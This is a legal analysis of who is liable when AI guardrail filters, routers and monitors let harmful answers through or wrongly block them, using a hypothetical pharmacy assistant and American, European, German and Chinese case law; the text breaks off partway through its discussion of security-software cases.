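# Who Is Responsible for AI Guardrails: Liability and Duties of the Companies That Filter, Route and Monitor

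## The layer between the model and the user

AI guardrails are controls that operate around an AI model while people are using it. Some block or rewrite a user's question or the model's answer. Others choose which model replies, or keep records of the traffic and search them for misuse. Guardrails differ from safety training, which a developer applies to the model itself. They are popular partly because they are convenient. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* (Burt, Maietta and Posniewski) points out that a business can put a filter around a general-purpose model without retraining it, and can update the filter separately.

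The company that runs a guardrail is often separate from both the model's developer and the business the user is dealing with. A guardrail intermediary is any party that filters, routes or monitors traffic between a model and its users, whether an independent company or a unit inside a larger one. When harmful material gets past an intermediary, or its software blocks an answer that somebody badly needed, several businesses have contributed to the result. American and European law mostly determines what each of them owed, and to whom, by applying rules written for other industries, such as publishing, manufacturing and web hosting.

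In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain's website has an advice assistant that gives written answers to patients' questions about medicines. The pharmacy is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI application in front of its own users or staff (the EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly). A model provider, the company that develops a model and offers it to others, sells access to a large model and to a smaller, cheaper one. The pharmacy reaches both through a gateway, a company whose servers choose between models and pass requests to them. The pharmacy also pays a filter vendor to check questions and answers. It has no contract with the model provider, and patients deal only with the pharmacy.

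### One request, step by step

Suppose a patient asks a pharmacy's application how often she should take her methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The application sends the model her question along with a system prompt (standing instructions that she does not see) and usually the earlier conversation. Other companies between the pharmacy and the model can add instructions too. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, notes that each organisation in the chain can see only its own additions, so the pharmacy may not know about text that changes the answer.

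The request then goes to an input filter. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the filter that Amazon's cloud business sells checks the prompt in parallel against every policy the customer has switched on. If the prompt breaks one, the application gets a preset message and the service discards the model's work. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes two alternatives to blocking. Masking swaps a personal detail, such as a name, for a tag, and detect mode reports a finding but lets the text through.

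At this stage the filter vendor has little more than the text of the question. It can block the question or remove a name from it, but it cannot see the patient's prescription or kidney function unless someone has typed them in, and there is no answer yet to judge. Its software also looks only for what its categories cover. Microsoft's list of risks that its guardrail service can detect includes hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, attempts to manipulate the model and leaks of personal data, but not wrong doses. The closest feature, which is in preview, checks whether an answer is grounded in source documents, and it would help only if the pharmacy had supplied the right leaflet. Microsoft trains and tests its classifiers for the four main content categories in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others, so a patient who writes in Polish gets a less thoroughly tested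 filter than one who writes in German.

The next layer is the router, which can reduce costs and improve reliability. *SEAR* (Zhang, Zheng and Xu, 2026), a paper by gateway developers, describes businesses that send simple tasks to cheap models and hard ones to stronger models. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, the documentation of a commercial gateway, explains how a customer can list models in order of preference. The gateway moves down the list if a model's providers are down, have exceeded their rate limit, or refuse to reply on content-moderation grounds. The last condition is awkward because a refusal may be a safety measure working as intended, yet a router with this setting handles it like a server fault.

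The gateway operator has the whole request, along with information the filter vendor lacks, such as which customer sent it, what each model costs and how often each one fails. The operator decides which company receives the patient's words. That choice affects what happens to them, because the model providers behind OpenRouter keep data for different periods and some may train on it. The operator usually can't see how a developer trained a model or why the model refused a request.

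Then the model writes its answer. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can generally see the exchange, but if a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may see nothing. Microsoft promises customers that prompts and answers for the models it hosts and sells directly are not available to OpenAI or the other developers. The promise protects the patient's privacy, but it also prevents the developer from learning from this traffic that its model is getting methotrexate wrong.

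Before the answer reaches the user, it passes through an output filter, which can release it, mask parts of it or replace it. This is the first check that can examine the answer itself, but timing is difficult because chat services often display an answer while the model is still writing it. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes a filter that holds text back until a sentence is complete, then checks the sentence before releasing it. The software company Redpanda's gateway similarly checks text in batches, but according to its documentation, it does not recall earlier batches when it blocks a later one. A patient could therefore read a dose without receiving the caution that followed it. If the check itself breaks down, Redpanda's gateway rejects the request, which is safer than letting it through when a user asks for a poem about explosives, but possibly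 worse in a medical emergency.

The pharmacy, not the filter vendor, decides what the patient sees after a block. When Microsoft's filter acts, the service returns either an error or an answer marked as cut short, and the customer's application determines what to display. The pharmacy could show a bare refusal, an emergency number or a button that calls a pharmacist.

An assistant that can act, for instance by reordering a prescription, needs checks in more places. Microsoft offers, in preview, scans of what such an agent sends to an outside tool and what the tool sends back. The agent's guardrail completely overrides the underlying model's guardrail, so a customer can inadvertently cancel a strict setting on the model by choosing a lax one for the agent.

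The log and the monitor come last. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, the gateway records speed, cost, length and errors for every request. An AI judge, run separately from the live service, reads only a sample of the conversations because judging all of them would cost too much. The monitor has the fullest view of anyone because it receives each sampled conversation's whole history up to the answer being judged, but the patient has usually read that answer by then. Microsoft's monitor is designed to detect customers who abuse the service, so it is unlikely to pick up a wrong answer to an honest question. Algorithms look for signs of abuse, AI models review a sample of the suspicious traffic, and Microsoft employees look at it where necessary. Approved customers can have the storage and human review switched off, although automated review may continue.

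### Who runs the steps

The industry has no settled terms for the layer between the model and the user. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) distinguishes a prompt guard, which inspects questions before they reach the model, from an AI gateway, which handles routing, usage limits, logging and caching between an application and a model provider. It adds a new category, a security layer between the user and the application. Product names don't follow these distinctions consistently, so for legal purposes it is more useful to ask who performs each step and who has a contract with whom.

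Model providers commonly run filters around their own models. Cloud hosts do the same for models that other companies developed, and they are often the only company the deployer has a contract with. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that a customer who uses a model through a cloud service may have no direct contract with the model's developer. The paper was written for a Brussels think tank, in a series that Microsoft and Apple, among others, supported or advised. Independent filter vendors sell only the filtering. Gateways sell access to many models, and some add their own filters or connect to another company's. The deployer also runs part of the guardrail, even if it writes no code, because it picks the categories, sets the thresholds and the order of the fallback list, and writes the message that appears after a block.

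Control over a single filter can therefore be split between AWS and its customer. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails from time to time and recommends that customers keep testing their own settings. The pharmacy's filter could start to behave differently even if nobody at the pharmacy changed it.

The brand on a filter does not reliably show who made it. In its *May 2026* release notes, the automation company UiPath announced that customers could switch on new guardrails against harmful content, and said that Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft classification service, powers them.

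Many firms also hold several of these roles at once. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants in AI supply chains into six groups. One group is intermediaries that supply services such as monitoring, and the paper notes that the infrastructure giants often supply these services themselves. A cloud company already has the servers, customers and billing, so a filter is another service it can sell. A label such as "cloud host" therefore settles very little legally. The same company may be a passive carrier when it transmits a prompt, a manufacturer when it sells a classifier and an investigator when its staff read flagged conversations, and its obligations may differ each time.

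### Two accidents

In the pharmacy's first accident, the large model declines to give dosing advice to the patient who asked about methotrexate. Following the pharmacy's fallback list, the gateway sends her question to the smaller model, which replies that she should take her tablets once a day. The correct interval for arthritis is once a week, and daily doses can kill. The filter vendor's software detects nothing hateful, violent or suggestive of self-harm, so it releases the answer. The patient follows it and becomes gravely ill. This error is called a miss, which means that a filter or monitor lets harmful material through or fails to flag it.

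Burt and colleagues describe this kind of failure, in which inaccurate medical guidance sounds plausible and contains no banned words. They work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in the field, and offer no test results. Their article is therefore weak evidence of how often the failure happens, though we can infer from the categories themselves that it can happen.

The other accident is the opposite error, a wrongful block, in which a filter stops lawful and harmless material. A man with toothache realises that he has taken far too much paracetamol over two days and asks the assistant what to do. He needs to be told to go to hospital at once, even though he feels well, because the antidote works best when given early. The input filter classifies his message as self-harm and blocks it. The pharmacy's application displays only an apology for being unable to help, and he goes to bed. A stricter setting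 on the same filter will usually reduce misses but increase wrongful blocks.

### The legal terms

A duty is an obligation the law places on one party for the benefit of another, or of the public. Liability is the legal consequence that a court or regulator can attach to conduct, most often an order to pay compensation. A party can breach a duty without being liable for damages. If the pharmacy never tests its assistant and by luck nobody is harmed, it may have fallen short of its duty of care and still owe nothing.

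Contracts create some duties, but the patient has a contract with the pharmacy at most. Her claims against the other companies will mostly rest on tort, the law of civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. The most common tort is negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this failure caused her injury. Continental European systems handle similar cases under general rules on fault. Her claim against the filter vendor would depend largely on whether a reasonable seller of filters to pharmacies would have tested for dosing errors, or at least told the pharmacy that it had not.

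Under strict liability, a defendant is liable even if it did everything a careful business would do. The usual example is the manufacturer of a defective product. The injured person normally still has to prove that the product was defective, that they were harmed, and that the defect caused the harm.

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrong. Secondary liability is liability for helping or enabling someone else's wrong, and it generally depends on what the helper knew or could control. If the patient argues that the gateway's operator was careless to treat a refusal as an outage, she is alleging a direct wrong. If a fraudster uses the same gateway to write letters that cheat pensioners, the pensioners could bring a secondary liability claim, alleging that the operator knew of the fraud and kept serving him.

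A safe harbour is a rule that frees a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. American copyright law has one for websites, which can avoid paying damages for their users' uploads if, among other things, they promptly remove infringing files after a proper notice. A company that doesn't meet the conditions loses this protection, but the claimant still has to prove her case.

### How far each company can see

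Most of these tests depend on what a company knew or could have done. The difficulty is that a company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but may know nothing about the rest of the supply chain. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this limit the "accountability horizon". The pharmacy knows its gateway and its filter vendor, but may not know whose classifier the vendor uses. The model provider sees an account that belongs to the gateway and may never learn that a pharmacy is using the model through it.

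Cobbe and colleagues base their argument on the structure of cloud services, not on a survey of what firms know, so the distance to the horizon in any given chain remains a question of fact. They mention "know your customer" checks and technical monitoring for misuse as ways to extend it, though such monitoring reaches only a step or two. Firms also sometimes limit what they can see on purpose, for good reasons. Microsoft, for example, promises to keep prompts away from model developers, and a patient would probably want her pharmacy to insist on that. If the law excused firms for anything they could not see, it would reward them for arranging not to look. But a rule that ignored the horizon would punish firms for respecting privacy.

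*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives further reasons why companies do not pass warnings down the chain. They keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and they may not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks also arise only when separately made parts are combined. The methotrexate accident arose this way, from a cautious refusal, a fallback rule meant for reliability and a filter meant for offensive content, each defensible on its own. The paper proposes allocating responsibility according to each participant's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria are sensible, but they do not identify a single responsible company in the pharmacy's case. The model provider's model produced the wrong sentence, the gateway switched models, and the pharmacy knew better than anyone that patients would ask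 about doses.

Such difficulties have led some scholars to stop trying to identify which party was at fault. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell of the article by Cobbe and co-authors mentions earlier arguments for strict liability, or for enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the harm its activity causes, whichever part of the business was at fault. Enterprise liability is easier to apply to a single firm than to five firms linked by little more than a data connection.

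Unequal bargaining power adds to the problem. Cobbe and colleagues stress that dependence in these chains is lopsided, because a small customer may be unable to operate without its cloud provider, while the provider would hardly notice losing the customer. Small customers typically get standard terms and have little chance of negotiating for test results or advance notice of changes.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how concentrated ties in the AI industry are. The researchers started with 36 large model providers, ran monthly web searches for news of their deals and used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After cleaning, the network contained 4,520 organisations. The best-connected tenth held about 80 percent of the established ties between companies and nearly 85 percent of the ties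 that concern AI models. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the rankings. They also linked parts of the network that otherwise had few connections, so a failure at one of them could spread widely.

These figures count reported relationships, not market shares, so a partnership announced in a press release counts as much as a contract on which a business depends. The search also started from the names of large model providers, including all five leaders, so it was bound to find many ties around them. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They conclude that concentration has been rising, and the top tenth's share and a standard measure of inequality do trend upwards. But their estimate of the effective number of equal-sized players also trends upwards, which suggests falling concentration. The finding that a few firms sit at the centre is therefore much better supported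 than the finding that concentration is rising.

The study gives separate concentration figures for chips, data and models, but not for guardrail services. The UiPath arrangement suggests why such a figure would be useful. A pharmacy worried about what its filter misses might sensibly buy a second one from a different vendor. If both vendors rent the same classifier, the second filter may repeat the first one's mistakes, and the pharmacy would have no easy way to find out.

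## Carrying an output or creating it

Lawmakers in America and Europe have long treated companies that relay other people's words more leniently than companies that write their own. A telephone company is not liable for a caller's lies, for example, while a newspaper can be liable for a false article. Around the turn of the century, this distinction became the basis of immunity for internet companies, which then mostly carried emails, posts and web pages. The distinction is hard to apply to guardrails, because the same software may relay one answer unchanged, black out a name in the next and rewrite a third.

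### The American rule

The main American immunity is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Under subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* quotes the statute's definition of a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because of the words "in part", two companies can both be content providers for the same sentence, in which case neither is immune.

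Many guardrail companies can probably show that they run an interactive computer service. The statutory definition covers suppliers of software that filters, screens, chooses, analyses or digests content, if the software gives many users access to a server.

Congress was responding to court rulings that held online services liable for offensive posts they failed to remove, on the ground that they had removed others. This made it safest not to moderate at all. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, recounted this history in an August 2026 opinion that FindLaw publishes. The court also restated that the section's immunity covers decisions to edit, remove or post material that comes entirely from third parties, but not the creation of content, and that it defeats any claim based on a duty that would require the defendant to monitor third-party content.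 Federal criminal law and intellectual property law, among others, fall outside the immunity.

Courts treat a service as having helped to create content if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision on Roommates.com, a flat-sharing website that required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, choosing from answers it supplied. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory profiles, but was immune for whatever users typed into an open comment box. It added that a site keeps its immunity if it corrects spelling or trims a message, but loses it if it deletes the "not" from "he did not steal the artwork", because that edit turns an innocent message into a libel.

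### The European rule

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 exempts three kinds of service from liability for the information they handle, each on different conditions. Article 4 covers a mere conduit, which transmits information that a user supplied or gives access to a network. A conduit is exempt if it did not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the contents. Article 5 covers caching, the automatic and temporary storage of information solely to make its onward transmission more efficient or secure. To stay exempt, a company that caches information must not change it, and must delete its copy promptly once it learns that the original has gone. Article 6 covers hosting, the storage of information at a user's request. A host is exempt if it has no actual knowledge of illegal content, or if it acts quickly once it gains that knowledge.

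All three exemptions require the company to play a neutral role. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe this role as merely technical and automatic processing of information. A company loses the exemption if it plays an active part that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. The exemptions never cover information that the company itself supplied. The EU's Court of Justice developed the neutrality requirement under an earlier directive. In a 2011 case about eBay, it held that a marketplace that helps sellers optimise or promote their offers may no longer be neutral.

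The exemptions limit liability for past harm, but they do not prevent a court from ordering a company to stop an infringement.

### Whose words are a model's answer?

Under either law, much depends on who supplied the information. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, list three possible sources of a model's answer: the speech in the training data, the developer's choices in training, and the randomness in how the model picks its words. A model can also produce a claim that nobody supplied. One version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley, a law professor, had misappropriated trade secrets. Lemley and his coauthors suspect that the model linked his name to the subject because he had written articles about it.

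They mainly argue that immunity depends on a system's technical design, so no single answer will suit every system. They separately consider an untuned model, a model restricted to quotations, one that retrieves documents, and one tuned on human feedback. These differences matter under the material-contribution test. If the pharmacy's assistant only copied passages from a medicine leaflet, the leaflet's publisher would have supplied the words, and the assistant would resemble a search engine. An assistant that paraphrases the leaflet produces its own wording. Tuning arguably makes the developer more like an author, since people rate sample answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. A developer that works hard to make its model's answers safer may therefore weaken its claim to immunity for the ones that still go wrong. Henderson and his co-authors reject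 both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want rules that encourage investment in specific safety mechanisms.

There is also a serious case for immunity. Jess Miers, an American scholar of internet law, argued in 2023 that ChatGPT merely applies an algorithm to third parties' material at a user's request, as a search engine does when it writes a preview of a page. Supporters can also cite the statutory definition, which covers software that analyses and digests content. The argument is strongest when the user dictates the harmful part, for example by asking for a letter that accuses a named neighbour of theft. It is much weaker for the invented claim about Lemley, which was not in the prompt or, as far as anyone knows, in the training data.

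American courts have said little about this directly. GZERO Media reported that at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting and would not be protected, but a justice's remark at a hearing is not binding. Companies have not always raised the defence. Fortune (2025) quoted an observer of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI who noted that the company had not claimed Section 230 protection. In August 2026, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described the immunity of products that evaluate, transform or summarise content as an open question.

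German courts have been more direct, but they have not agreed. On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court decided LG München I (2026) (26 O 869/26), a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. A publishing house and a related company objected to the overview that appeared when someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for a scam, a term that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview contained the answer yes, a list of typical tricks and advice on what to do. It had confused the publishers with unrelated businesses.

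The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because it used its own words and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They reasoned that only Google had influence over the AI and its algorithms. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can be defamatory even if the article corrects it. The judges also worried that the victims would otherwise have no effective remedy, since the linked websites had never made the false claims. They therefore held Google directly liable and found that it could not rely on the hosting exemption in Article 6 or on the German rule that a search engine need act only after notice of an obvious violation.

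This was a first-instance ruling on an interim injunction, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google would challenge it. The court suggested that a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide the point because the publishers had complained in February.

Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that named cheap imitations of its brands. The court held that a reasonably attentive user would see the answers as a new format for search results, not as Google's own content, and that Google did not steer what they contained. The rulings differ partly because a trade mark claim requires the defendant to have used the mark in its own commercial communication. The facts also differed, since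 the Berlin answers summarised comparisons that third parties had actually published. But the two courts plainly disagree about how users understand an overview and how much control Google has over it.

Google ran the search engine, the model and the display, so neither court had to divide responsibility between companies. The Guangzhou Internet Court's Ultraman judgment of February 2024 concerned a service split between companies. The defendant's website offered AI image generation but sent users' requests to another firm's model through a programming interface. Users who asked for Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, received close copies of the character. The court held the website's operator liable for infringing copyright and faulted it for having no complaints channel, no warning to users and no label on the images. It ordered the operator to prevent further copies, for example by filtering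 keywords, and to pay 10,000 yuan. It refused to order the operator to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model.

The operator's position was close to the pharmacy's because both offer the public a service under their own name. Under the Guangzhou court's approach, it is not a defense that someone else's model produced the output. The judgment is weaker authority against a gateway that users never see. It also would not apply directly in the United States, where Section 230 does not cover copyright claims.

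### AI that moderates and AI that writes

American courts have ruled more often on companies that use AI to handle users' material, which is closer to what a guardrail does. Jeremy Ryan, a digital artist, sued X after it suspended seven of his accounts, arguing that X lost its immunity by using AI to moderate. A federal judge in California disagreed in December 2024. *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230* quotes the judge's reasoning that the content on the accounts was still Ryan's, whether X, its AI system or some combination of them made the decision. Goldman, the law professor who wrote it and who generally defends a broad Section 230, adds that third-party content remains third-party content whatever happens to it.

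That principle is harder to maintain when the AI writes the content. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a case about fraudulent adverts on Facebook, another judge in the same district refused to dismiss the claim on Section 230 grounds. According to Finnegan, a law firm, Meta had supplied tools that affected how the adverts looked and optimised them to attract users. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), investors who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the false text and images in the adverts that deceived them. The judge accepted that the scammers had inspired the wording, but said "that language is still the creation of Meta".

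On the same day, the same judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs, financial professionals whose likenesses the scammers had used in fake endorsements, complained mainly that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts. The judge considered those algorithms neutral tools for distributing the scammers' own content. Goldman (2026) suggests in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 does not protect anything new that a model adds, as opposed to text it copies verbatim from users or its index.

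The courts in *Forrest* and *Bouck* ruled only on the allegations and left Meta's actual contribution as a question of fact. The investors in *Bouck* also gained little from defeating the immunity, because the judge dismissed their case in June. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to make the false statements, the claim was really one of securities fraud, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law.

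The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has gone furthest in narrowing the immunity. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's recommendation feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which dares people to choke themselves. TikTok had not made or altered the video, but the court held that TikTok's selection of videos for her was the company's own expression and fell outside Section 230. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had recognised that platforms make expressive choices when they curate posts. The judge in *Ryan* instead read *Moody* to mean that the First Amendment would probably also defeat the claims that Section 230 barred.

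Other appeals courts had earlier held that algorithms that recommend content are protected, according to Crowell & Moring's note. If courts outside the Third Circuit followed *Anderson*, a company whose guardrail selects between answers could be responsible for the selection even if the guardrail never changed a word. But the Third Circuit left open a different result for a video that a user finds by searching, and an answer to a patient's question is closer to a search result than to an unrequested recommendation.

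### Five things a guardrail does to an answer

What matters first is whether the guardrail company is independent of the model provider. If the provider counts as the creator of the wrong methotrexate dose, that hurts the provider but helps the gateway and the filter vendor, because for them the answer is then information from "another information content provider". A provider that runs the filter itself can't attribute the answer to another company. An outside vendor can therefore have immunity when it runs the same software that the provider would run without immunity.

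**Passing an answer on unchanged** is the easiest act to defend in the United States. If the patient sues the filter vendor for releasing the sentence about daily tablets, she is treating the vendor as the publisher of somebody else's words, so her claim would need another basis, such as a defect in the vendor's own product or a broken promise. This principle is well established for websites, but the rulings above did not involve an independent AI filter or gateway.

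European law is less certain here. A gateway that forwards a question to the model the pharmacy named looks like a conduit. The recitals to the Digital Services Act mention reverse proxies, servers that stand in front of other servers and relay their traffic, as an example of a caching service. But a router that picks the model also chooses who receives the patient's question, which Article 4 does not allow. The router has a better argument about the answer, because that goes back to whoever asked. It must still show that the model provider "supplied" the answer as a user of the router's service, and Articles 4 to 6 do not settle that point.

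**Blocking** is a classic publisher's decision in American law. The man who asked about paracetamol resembles Ryan in some ways, because the software blocked his own words. Subsection (c)(1) would therefore probably defeat a claim that treats the block as a publishing decision, and subsection (c)(2) separately protects certain good-faith blocking. But Ryan lost access to accounts, and a judge might look harder for a way around the immunity when a block has contributed to liver failure. The pharmacy wrote the apology that replaces the blocked text, however, so it is responsible for that message.

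The European exemptions hardly protect a company from a claim over a wrongful block. They cover liability for information that the company transmits or stores, but the man complains that he received nothing useful. Ordinary contract and fault rules would decide his claim.

**Redacting** usually leaves the American immunity in place, because removing a patient's name from an answer doesn't affect whether the dose is right. The immunity stops applying when the edit itself helps make the answer harmful, as in the example of the deleted "not". If masking software misclassified "Monday" in "take this on Monday only" as a personal detail and replaced it with a tag, it could turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one, and the vendor would have contributed to what caused the harm. The rule is reasonably clear, but applying it would require evidence of what the answer contained before and after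 redaction.

In Europe, redaction may carry more legal risk, because a company that removes a name to protect a patient's privacy could lose a liability exemption it would have kept by leaving the text unchanged. To qualify for the exemption, a conduit or cache must not modify the information, and the recitals allow technical manipulations only if they preserve the information's integrity. Removing a name changes the text. A vendor that stores the text could try the hosting exemption, which doesn't expressly ban changes, but it would still have to show that its role was neutral.

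**Rewriting** probably makes the intermediary a creator of whatever it adds. If a filter replaces a blunt answer with a gentler one and introduces a wrong dose, *Bouck* points towards liability in America, and the Munich judgment does so in Europe. The case is harder if the filter improves the tone but leaves the model's wrong dose unchanged. In America, the vendor could argue that it contributed nothing to the error. That argument might be weaker in Europe, because the Munich judges gave weight to wording and structure as well as to new factual claims. Courts in both places are moving in the same direction, but the evidence for this comes from early-stage, first-instance rulings.

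**Adding hidden instructions** is the least settled act. When a company in the chain attaches an instruction to the patient's prompt, the instruction is plainly the company's own information, but the answer comes from the model. An American court would probably ask whether the instruction contributed to the unlawful part of the answer. "Do not reveal personal details" has nothing to do with a wrong dose, but "Give one clear figure and leave out warnings" might have caused the harm, much as Roommates.com's compulsory questions produced discriminatory profiles. Crowell & Moring gives platforms the cautious advice to avoid prompt design and defaults that steer outputs based on their content, but steering outputs in this way is the purpose of a safety company's instructions.

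In the EU, the company would have difficulty claiming to be a conduit, because adding text to a question changes the information in transit. The Berlin reasoning would not help it much either. Google won partly because it did not steer the contents of its AI answers, and a hidden instruction is meant to steer the answer. It is unclear whether a court would attribute the whole answer to the company or only the part that its instruction influenced.

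### Winning later

Until recently, American companies could argue that Section 230 protected them from standing trial as well as from liability. Meta made this argument while defending against thousands of lawsuits over the design of Facebook and Instagram. When the trial court allowed some claims to proceed, Meta appealed immediately instead of waiting for the case to end. Federal courts allow such appeals in only a few situations, mainly when a later appeal could not protect the right at stake. A right not to stand trial can qualify because an appeal after the trial could not restore it.

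On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit. The judges wanted an explicit guarantee that no trial would take place, and found none. Meta pointed to the words "no cause of action may be brought", but the court read that clause as a rule that overrides inconsistent state law. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

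The decision did not narrow what Section 230 protects. A defendant can still ask a judge to dismiss a claim at the start, as Meta did successfully in *Suddeth*. If the judge refuses, the defendant can seek permission for an early appeal, but the trial court in Meta's litigation had already denied one such request. State courts may follow different procedures. Massachusetts's highest court accepted an early appeal from Meta and then ruled against it, according to *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (Goldman, 2026).

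The cost of the August ruling to a guardrail company depends on what its software does. A gateway that only relays answers has a good chance of early dismissal, because it will usually be clear from the complaint that the words came from someone else. A vendor that redacts, rewrites or adds instructions is more likely to face a dispute about what it contributed. It may then have to hand over logs, prompts and test results, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court considers whether it was immune. A large cloud company can afford that more easily than a small filter vendor, which may prefer to settle a claim it would eventually have won.

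## Legal protection for those who block

A company can claim the protection in Section 230(c)(1) for relaying other people's words even if it filters nothing. Congress wrote a separate protection for filtering in subsection (c)(2). Goldman (2009), in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)*, described it as the rarely litigated companion to (c)(1). Subsection (c)(2) grew out of two New York lawsuits against early online services, one that moderated its users' posts and one that did not.

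### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe gave subscribers access to an electronic library of publications and forums. One publication on its journalism forum carried allegedly defamatory statements about another newsletter. CompuServe had hired an outside company to manage the forum and had no chance to review the text before it went online. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), a federal judge ruled for CompuServe without a trial. According to the Digital Media Law Project, he compared CompuServe to a library, book store or newsstand because it could not feasibly examine everything it carried.

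In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy, an online service, was the publisher of posts on its financial bulletin board that accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of criminal fraud. Prodigy had advertised a family-oriented service and likened itself to a newspaper. Its software scanned every post for offensive language, and contractors called board leaders could delete messages. Prodigy objected that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day. The judge answered that Prodigy had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control", and had to accept the legal consequences.

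Prodigy became answerable for libel because it screened posts for bad language, even though its software did not look for libel. The pharmacy's filter similarly looks for hate and self-harm but not wrong doses. The judge doubted that his ruling would make services give up moderation, because he presumed that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the added risk.

Members of Congress were less confident. Representative Chris Cox warned that this kind of liability was deterring companies from offering software that parents could use to block pornography. Congress passed Section 230 the following year.

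### The two halves of subsection (c)(2)

*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, the official U.S. Code text of Section 230, divides the protection into two parts. Subparagraph (A) protects a provider or user of an interactive computer service that voluntarily and in good faith restricts access to material it considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Subparagraph (B) protects any action taken to give others "the technical means to restrict access" to such material.

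A website that deletes a post would therefore rely on (A), and a company that sells blocking software would rely on (B). Unlike (A), (B) does not mention good faith or voluntary action. It also mistakenly refers to material described in "paragraph (1)", which describes no objectionable material. The Code's editors suggest reading this as "subparagraph (A)".

The definition of an "access software provider" in subsection (f)(4) fits guardrail companies well, even though it dates from 1996. It covers providers of tools that filter, screen, choose, forward or translate content.

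Section 230 does not shield companies that read private messages from claims under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the main federal law against intercepting communications, or similar state laws. If a patient claims that a filter vendor unlawfully intercepted her medical questions, the vendor cannot use (c)(2) as a defense, though she would still have to prove the interception.

### What the security software cases decided

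Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed software that showed them adverts. Kaspersky's security program classified the software as adware and, according to Zango, blocked it even when customers tried to allow it. Zango sued for interference with its business. In *Zango Inc v. Kaspersky Lab Inc* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that section 230(c)(2)(B) of the Communications Decency Act protected Kaspersky.

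Zango argued that Kaspersky was not an interactive computer service because it did not connect anyone to the internet. The court disagreed because the definition requires only that multiple users have access to a server, and Kaspersky's customers contacted its servers for updates. The judges accepted that the protection would not cover updates delivered on CD. But they rejected the concern that every program with online updates would gain immunity, since a word processor or video game does not filter anything.

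Kaspersky, not its customer, decided what counted as malware, but this did not matter to the court because a dissatisfied customer could uninstall the program and buy another. The court did not decide whether Zango's software was "objectionable" or whether (B) contains an unwritten requirement of good faith, because Zango had not raised either argument in time.

Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried about where it might lead. He imagined a web browser that secretly removed any website critical of its maker from search results. He reasoned that competition could not correct this because users who did not know about the blocking would have no reason to switch.

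The same court faced a version of this problem ten years later. Malwarebytes and Enigma both sold security software, and for eight years neither had flagged the other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of potentially unwanted programs to include those that, in its view, users did not seem to like. It immediately began flagging two of Enigma's most popular products. Enigma alleged that the new definition was a pretext for taking its customers.

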